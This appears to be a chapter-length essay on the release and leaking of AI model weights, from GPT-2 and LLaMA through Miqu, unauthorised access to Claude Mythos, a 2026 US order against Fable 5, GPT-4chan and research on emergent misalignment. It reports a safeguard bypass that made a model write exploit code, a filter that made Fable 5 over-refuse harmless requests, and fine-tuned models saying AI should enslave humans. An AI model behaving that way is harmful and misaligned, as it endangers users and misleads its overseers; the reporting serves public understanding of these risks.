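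Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Developers write the code for a large model to suit a particular kind of chip, so anyone building on that code tends to stay with the same supplier. Gokaslan said that Google wanted more papers showing what its chips could do, and Nvidia had the same reason to publish code for its own. Google's cloud computers trained Leahy's model, the Brown model, Grover and Salesforce's model. Google's programme let people with the skill to copy GPT-2 do so even if they couldn't otherwise afford it, which increased N in the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

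The business software company Salesforce published its model, CTRL, in September. At 1.6 billion weights, it was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce asked people not to use it to promote violence or hate, and admitted that the request had no legal force. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, but did not consult OpenAI's policy team. They argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums don't work, and that a model's effects depend mostly on what people do with it after release.

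Salesforce, the Brown students and Grover's lead author argued that defenders need powerful models to detect fake text. Shevlane is sceptical because websites would have to run detectors over everything their users write, and later models might write too well for any detector to catch. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest GPT-2's output, which OpenAI judged too unreliable to use by itself.

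### The full release and the missing misuse

On 5 November 2019 OpenAI published the largest GPT-2. By then people could download several similar models, and the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that this had contributed to the decision. OpenAI gave other reasons too, including that the largest version's writing was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the writing out of ten, the largest version scored 6.91 and the public one 6.72.

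OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that they found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, which had faded by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was building tools to do it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

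This test was short and partial, because a full-size model had been public for less than three months and OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Still, hindsight has not made GPT-2 look much more dangerous. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less effect than he had feared. OpenAI had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but he thought that in practice abuse spread once simple interfaces made the tools easy for everyone to use.

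Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. Clark suspects it also backfired. He thinks fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the lab wrong. The interviews partly support this. Leahy found the project exciting because the model was off limits, and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse assumes a fixed number of actors, but withholding GPT-2 seems to have added some. Giving more researchers access might have removed part of the motive to replicate it, though Google would still have wanted to demonstrate its chips.

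Leahy held back only one model. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to copy GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he described the plan to train a full-size model of that type and "release it as open source". In June 2021 the group published GPT-J, then the largest open model in the style of GPT-3, according to the Wikipedia biography *Connor Leahy*. He later campaigned on the risks of AI.

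The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen sharply since 2019. Clark estimated that a training run that cost about $50,000 then would cost around $250 in 2024. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, spent three hours and about $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy put OpenAI's original cost at about $43,000, the same figure Leahy estimated for his own model. Even if every group had held back in 2019, a hobbyist could now build a model like GPT-2 in an afternoon. Training one of today's leading models costs far more than a student can afford, so a student who wants one has to obtain existing weights.

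## LLaMA, 2023: a release to researchers that leaked within days

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, after which anyone could download them in a few hours. Copying GPT-2 in 2019 had taken borrowed chips and weeks of work.

### Access by application

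Meta's executives had argued over the release in the first weeks of 2023. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's researchers in Paris had nearly finished a model called Genesis and wanted to publish it openly. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, had long held that openness would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up with its rivals. The legal and policy teams objected, reminding colleagues of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Mark Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly. Meta renamed the model LLaMA and gave 4,000 outside researchers access to it.

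Restricting the release to researchers looks like a compromise between the two camps. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would consider applications case by case from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It argued that too few researchers had access to large models, and that this was slowing work on the models' bias, toxicity and tendency to make things up.

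Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA*, Meta then emailed each approved applicant a download link, which they pasted into a short script that fetched the files.

### Why the size mattered

The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020 and offered only as a hosted model, had 175 billion. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion version nevertheless beat GPT-3 on most standard tests. It scored 78.1 to GPT-3's 60.5 on yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, though GPT-3 was slightly ahead on everyday physical reasoning, 81.0 to 80.1. The largest LLaMA was competitive with Google's PaLM, which was eight times its size, but scored a few points lower on a broad set of exam questions.

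The small models did so well because Meta trained them for unusually long. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power for training can use it on a bigger model or on more text. An influential 2022 analysis had covered which mix reaches a given performance with the least training computation, and its recommendations included training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Touvron and colleagues cared more about the computing power needed each time the finished model is used. They trained the two smaller models on a trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, and found that the 7-billion-weight model was still improving at a trillion.

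Training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price then, the final run alone would have cost about $2 million.

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory. Meta's files used 16 bits per weight, and users soon made versions with fewer. The memory needed for the weights alone is easy to work out:

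| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 13 GB | 7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
| GPT-3 | 350 GB | 175 GB | 88 GB |

A good laptop in 2023 had at least 16 GB of memory. Even if GPT-3 had leaked and been compressed to four bits per weight, hardly any individuals could have run it. The two smallest LLaMA models fitted on machines that millions of people already owned.

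### The torrent and the takedown notices

The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the leak to 3 March. A user called "llamanon" posted a BitTorrent link in a 4chan thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with Meta's official ones, told The Verge they matched.

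On 3 March someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub. They titled the request "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it. The next day another request pointed to copies on Hugging Face.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found a quicker way to get the files. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through what had already arrived and found the leaker's own download link from Meta, which still worked. He shared the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then copied the files to a storage service run by the company Cloudflare. Most such services charge for each gigabyte that people download, which would have made 235 GB of weights expensive to give away, but Cloudflare's didn't charge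 for downloads. His download script was working again 90 minutes later, and he assumed that thousands of people had used it.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down the copies there, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's page, alleging that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This did not affect the torrent, which Presser had written two weeks earlier "isn't going anywhere." The repositories offered a script for downloading the weights from somewhere else, so removing them only made LLaMA harder to find.

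### Who leaked it

The journalists who covered the leak did not identify llamanon. Meta refused to tell The Verge where the copy had come from, and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

The best clue to who leaked the files is the download link. Presser thought it pointed to an approved applicant rather than an employee, because Meta sent such links to outsiders. He also expected that Meta could match the link against its records, in which case Meta probably knows whose it was. That wouldn't prove who posted the files, since an approved researcher could have passed the link to a student or lost control of an email account.

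An identifying mark deters a leaker only if the leaker knows about it, and Presser believed llamanon had included the link by accident. If the weights were identical to everyone else's, as Di Ferrante's comparison suggests, a more careful leaker could have removed the evidence by deleting one line from a script.

Meta could hardly have relied on all 4,000 recipients to keep the weights private. Even if each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 98% (1 − (1 − q)^N, with q = 0.001 and N = 4,000), although some recipients may have received the weights after the leak.

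### What people built in the following weeks

Meta's own code needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory to run the smallest model, according to Analytics India Magazine. Over the first weekend, users compressed the model enough to run it on a single RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Within days people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, and on an old Pixel 5 phone, where it took a second per token, as Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The largest model needed better hardware, but one user quoted by Presser ran it at eight bits per weight on a single A100, rented for $1.50 an hour.

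LLaMA was still awkward to use, because Meta had trained it only to continue text. Presser advised users to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let it finish the sentence, because asking "What's the theory of relativity?" would not work well. The first results people posted on Twitter were also poor. Presser blamed bad default settings in Meta's code, and he got much better text after correcting them. Turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT required fine-tuning, which Presser guessed on 6 March that somebody would manage within two years.

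On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that followed instructions. The Stanford team used one of OpenAI's hosted models to generate 52,000 examples of instructions with answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them. In the team's preliminary tests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. Futurism reported that the examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100.

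The Stanford team's fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 chip-hours, according to Willison. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text, so, judging from the figure for the largest model, Meta must have used something like 75,000 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-weight model. The Stanford team changed that model's behavior with about one three-thousandth as much computation.

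People soon built on the derivatives too. The research group LMSYS fine-tuned LLaMA into the chatbot Vicuna, and by 19 April other researchers had combined Vicuna with an image-recognition model to make LLaVA, which could discuss pictures. Willison (2023) found its demo impressive. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, the Hugging Face user edmundronald asked for a way to download Vicuna by BitTorrent. Another user suggested that a torrent would protect the model from a copyright notice by Meta.

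Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse any requests, so the first "uncensored" versions had no safeguards to remove. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected the 13-billion-parameter model to the chat service Discord as a bot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Developers later began training chat versions to refuse requests.

### What depended on the leak

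Much of this work could have happened without the torrent. Ortega said his download was legitimate, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The Stanford team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, which suggests that it had not used the leaked files. llama.cpp contained no weights, and an approved researcher could have written it. In April one of its contributors, Justine (2023), was still telling new users to request access from Meta.

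Without the leak, though, few people outside research could have used Alpaca's published recipe or llama.cpp, because both required LLaMA. The New York Times reports that Meta soon received more than 100,000 requests for access. If Meta approved only the original 4,000, at least 96% of applicants did not get access. Its invitation to apply also did not cover hobbyists like those on 4chan.

The leak also let people use LLaMA without giving Meta their names or accepting its licence. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that careful researchers kept to Meta's terms while everyone else could use the model as they liked. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said this left the model "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked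 for it.

How much the leak added also depends on what was already public. BLOOM was open, and so was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, the group Connor Leahy had co-founded. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no open model could compete with the best private ones. LLaMA came much closer, at a size people could use at home.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably". They argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, given how few protections there were, and that it appeared not to have made any meaningful assessment of the risk.

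They wrote that ChatGPT refused a request for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA complied. They also mentioned that people were using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford had taken Alpaca down. They wrote that OpenAI could change ChatGPT when people abused it, whereas an open model would always be available to criminals.

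The senators conceded that outside researchers can find and fix flaws, that full access permits research a hosted model does not, and that leaving AI to a few large companies could stifle competition. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, and whether it had considered hosting the model or letting researchers work with it in a controlled environment run by Meta.

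The leak was probably foreseeable. Meta could say in its defence that it had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way, and Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. But interest in language models had grown sharply since ChatGPT's launch the previous November, and Meta was relying on thousands of people to keep the weights private. The New York Times later reported the lawyers' warnings, so somebody at Meta had at least discussed what might go wrong.

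The letter is less convincing on harm. Anyone can write a begging note without a language model, and the senators did not show how much LLaMA would help a fraudster. LLaMA does save a lot of time for a fraudster who wants thousands of different notes, but that fraudster could also have disguised the purpose and asked ChatGPT.

Defenders of openness had made their case before the letter arrived. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open models prevented a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, and thought bad people tended to lack the talent, dedication and time needed to use a language model for evil. LeCun made a commercial argument. "The platform that will win will be the open one," he said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald.

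### Llama 2 and Meta's later changes of course

On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes up to 70 billion weights. Meta's *Llama 2* offers the model to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". The new licence allowed many commercial uses but not others, such as unlawful ones. People still requested a link by email, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta also published chat versions trained to be safer, although anyone could fine-tune them again.

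LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, had pressed for the wide release. Fortune (2024) reports that they expected it to improve the model faster and at lower cost, at a time when Meta was far behind in AI. The leak may have made the decision easier, since restricting access to the first LLaMA had brought Meta criticism without keeping the weights private. Other companies, including France's Mistral, built on Llama 2, and one of Mistral's versions also leaked.

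Meta kept publishing model weights through Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not publish the weights. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

In October Meta partly reversed itself with Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download. It has 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at a time, and runs on two top-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received extra safety training because its weights would be open, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it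 is a safety-trained copy of Muse Spark 1.2 and places it behind the best Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open's licence requires companies with monthly revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Meta.

A few days earlier Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping on its own servers. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta now publishes an older model, whereas in early 2023 it gave thousands of outsiders its best language model.

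### The forecasts of March 2023

When the leak became known, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." CyberScoop warned that users might fine-tune LLaMA to write malware or explain how to build explosives. The Verge quoted two researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. Presser recalled the alarm over GPT-2, which had not caused widespread harm, and doubted that LLaMA would either.

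Three months later, the senators had every reason to list the worst examples they could find, but they cited only dating profiles and a withdrawn demo. Adding Ortega's bot and some racist text that, according to The New York Times, Stanford researchers got the model to write does not make the list much more alarming. None of these examples resembles what Ladish expected.

This is only weak evidence that the leak did little harm. Readers can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, and Meta has no records of people running LLaMA at home. Three months is also a short time to build a criminal business. The leak's effects after July 2023 are almost impossible to isolate, because anyone who wanted a model of this kind could get Llama 2 from Meta. For instance, reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models are weak evidence about the leak's effects if those users could have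 downloaded a later model openly. The leak's main effect was to give the public such a model four and a half months early.

Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, had made a broader prediction, writing that with more models in circulation, "you're rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". LLaMA's record alone can't refute that, particularly since LLaMA was much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the torrent appeared. Clark also predicted a "race to the bottom" in which companies would move from tight control of their models to none, because Meta could stand out by being open. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI feared the opposite, that the leak would damage companies' trust in academics and make them less willing to share. For the next two years, Meta behaved as Clark had predicted.

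## Miqu, 2024, and Claude Mythos, 2026: leaked weights compared with leaked access

On 28 January 2024 a user called miqudev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face and said almost nothing about it. It was an early model from the French company Mistral, and a customer's employee had leaked it. In April 2026 outsiders gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release. They could use the model on the servers where it ran, but there is no sign that they got the weights.

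### Working out what Miqu was

On the day of the upload, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, where the LLaMA torrent had appeared a year earlier. miqudev had uploaded three compressed versions of *miqu-1-70b*, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so these versions used roughly 3 to 5.5 bits per weight.

miqudev's only hint was that users should format their prompts as they would for a Mistral model. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". On one standard test Miqu scored just behind Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral offered only on its own servers, and Second State, a software company, asked whether this was Mistral Medium itself. In most of the users' first tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral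 becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because Mistral had released Mixtral by posting a torrent.

Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. He called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", and said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

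### What a watermark can do

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden pattern that the developer can recognise. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can tell which customer received a leaked copy. Seven yes-or-no marks are enough to distinguish 100 customers, because they can form 128 combinations.

One way to make a mark is to pick a million weights in secret and nudge them all up for "yes" or down for "no". To read the mark, the developer subtracts its own unmarked weights from the leaked ones and averages the differences over that million. Suppose compression has added a random error to each weight, typically a hundred times as large as the nudge. If the errors are independent, their average over a million weights is about a thousand times smaller than a typical error. The nudge is then about ten times as large as the remaining error and easy to detect. All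 seven marks together would change only 0.01% of the weights in a model of Miqu's size.

Such a watermark identifies a copy but not the person who leaked it. If fifty of a customer's employees can open the file, the customer still has to find out which of them posted it. Two customers can also compare their copies, find the weights that differ, and scramble them. Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had helped to trace the leak.

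A watermark also doesn't stop anyone from copying or running the model. It can only deter leakers, and Mistral's public response to Miqu was mild.

### How Mistral responded and what people built

Mensch proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the model's description, and did not publicly ask for the files to be taken down. The change history of miqudev's page lists the edit as accepted. Mistral could joke about the leak because it had newer models and gave away the weights of some of them.

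One user asked Hugging Face to remove Miqu, out of respect for Mistral and to avoid a precedent that might discourage other companies from sharing models. In the discussion that followed, titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person promised to re-upload the model if it disappeared and another planned to share it by torrent. A third quoted an anonymous Discord user's suggestion to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder". Hugging Face still listed all three files in April 2025.

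A user called 152334H soon expanded the compressed weights into the usual 16-bit format. This could not restore the precision lost in compression, but it let people use ordinary tools to fine-tune the model or merge it with others. For example, wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF* alternates blocks of layers from Miqu with blocks from another model of the same size. Each has 80 layers, and the combined model has 137 layers and about 120 billion weights. wolfram copied the layers unchanged, so the merge needed no training.

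The makers knew that these models had an uncertain legal status. wolfram warned that the model came from "a leaked asset" and had no licence. The description of another merge, *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, includes the line "Mistral has been cool about it so far", but also advice that people should limit themselves to personal use and accept the legal risk themselves.

wolfram's files were still available in August 2026, though the page showed only five downloads in the previous month. People had much better open-weight models to choose from by then. Even in 2024 the leak's marginal effect was probably small, because anyone could already download Mixtral, which was about as good.

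### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to let them fix their own products first. Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

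Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's login. They guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

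The group could send requests to Mythos Preview and, the source said, to several other unreleased Anthropic models. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had no indication of access beyond the contractor's environment or of a breach of its own systems, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Without the weights, the group could not run the model on their own machines, retrain it or give copies to others.

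People with leaked access to Claude Mythos could save its answers, and closing their account would not delete those. They would also still know about any serious software flaws they had found. Saved answers can also help train another model, as they did with Alpaca.

It is unclear how the breach ended. On 23 April, sixteen days after the announcement, the group reportedly still had access. VKTR reported that later that month Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off or whether it knew how they had got in. Anthropic's first public comment was that it was "investigating a report", so it may have learned of the intrusion from journalists. A developer can shut out an intruder only after noticing one, and this group had at least two weeks to use the model.

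David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Mistral and Anthropic had both trusted an outside organisation, and in each case one person there was enough to cause the leak. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess. A state might find its own way in, but the group's success is little evidence that one had, because the group had a member with a working login and details from another company's breach.

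The Miqu leak gave the public a model that people could modify, while the Mythos breach let a handful of people use, but not modify, a far more capable one.

### The order of June 2026

In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June the company had released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

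At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic as saying that the government had given the company 90 minutes.

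The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this on Thursday. The government reportedly also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method, but the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

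Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the method was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that if governments recalled models for weaknesses like this one, new releases would stop across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

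The White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused.

Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, so the marginal effect of this method seems to have been small. But within about two weeks Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, which suggests that the demand for a fix was reasonable. The filter made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests.

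The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious weaknesses quickly.

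### The cost of being able to withdraw a model

Fable 5's users lost access to the model overnight, though hardly any had done anything wrong. They included British hospitals, companies and researchers, according to the MP Al Carns. Three days after the order, about 100 security experts demanded its reversal in an open letter. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* that they wrote the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". A few early testers, including Cisco, still had the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business.

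A government can also use this power for bad reasons. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or the result of an extreme view of national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders had little basis for judging because the government had not published its evidence.

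Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might also tell the government less about their models after the order. Amazon had reported a weakness, and within about a day a competitor's model was offline around the world.

Foreign politicians took the order as a warning about depending on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't be cut off this way, though it needs suitable hardware and staff to maintain it.

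On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, launched the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. About six weeks later, investigators of a break-in at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, after closed American tools had refused to analyse the attacker's code. No government order can take GLM-5.2 away from people who have downloaded it, including any who want to use it for attacks.

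## GPT-4chan and emergent misalignment: how little it takes to change a model's aims

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically, sometimes with very little data. In 2022 one man fine-tuned an open-weight model to imitate a hateful message board. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It is much less clear whether such training gives a model new aims.

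### Kilcher's bots on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where anonymous users trade racist and misogynist material. The posts came from a public dataset of more than 134 million, according to *Automated Trolling*, a case study from the University of Pittsburgh. Kilcher then let several bots running the model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board without identifying themselves as bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in 48 hours, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He presented the project in a video titled "This is the worst AI ever" and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

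Hugging Face said it had decided, after much internal debate, to leave the model up because Kilcher's description and video warned about its problems, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser. On 7 June its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced a hurriedly built gate that limited who could download the files. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", as Fortune (2022) reported. Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient.

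Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a joint statement condemning Kilcher. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but they objected to Kilcher releasing undisclosed bots on the public.

Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that the board was already so toxic that his bots made no difference, and that "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt by this". In the debate preserved on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one participant wanted access rules like those for medical datasets, some of which require applicants to pass a course in research ethics. Kilcher challenged a critic to name one concrete harm that people could not cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

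This argument about marginal effect has some force, because GPT-J and the posts were both public and anyone with the skill could have made the same model. But most of the people who downloaded GPT-4chan probably couldn't have made it, or wouldn't have bothered, and Kilcher saved them the work. Still, his critics do not seem to have produced the example he asked for.

The model continued to circulate after the takedown. The Gradient reports that several people offered copies elsewhere and shared links on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's Discord server. The *GPT-4chan* page in the documentation for text-generation-webui, a program that runs models on home computers, told users that Hugging Face had shut the model down and that they would have to find it somewhere else. A mirror of the program's files still included that page in October 2024.

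Kilcher chose hateful text to train GPT-4chan, and the model predictably wrote hateful text. Its one unexpected result was beating GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. They first described it in February 2025 and published a longer account in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the reply contains a security flaw but no warning about it.

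The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the team expected. But it also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, some praised Nazi ideology, and others offered violent or illegal advice.

To measure the effect, the team repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored each answer for harm and coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

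In the study's control groups, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent behind the examples. A programmer who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is presumably hostile.

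The team also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad malice when asked innocent questions. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers nobody had asked for. A person with a harmful goal would find the obedient model far more useful. The insecure-code model looks more like one with unaligned goals of its own, if it has any goals at all.

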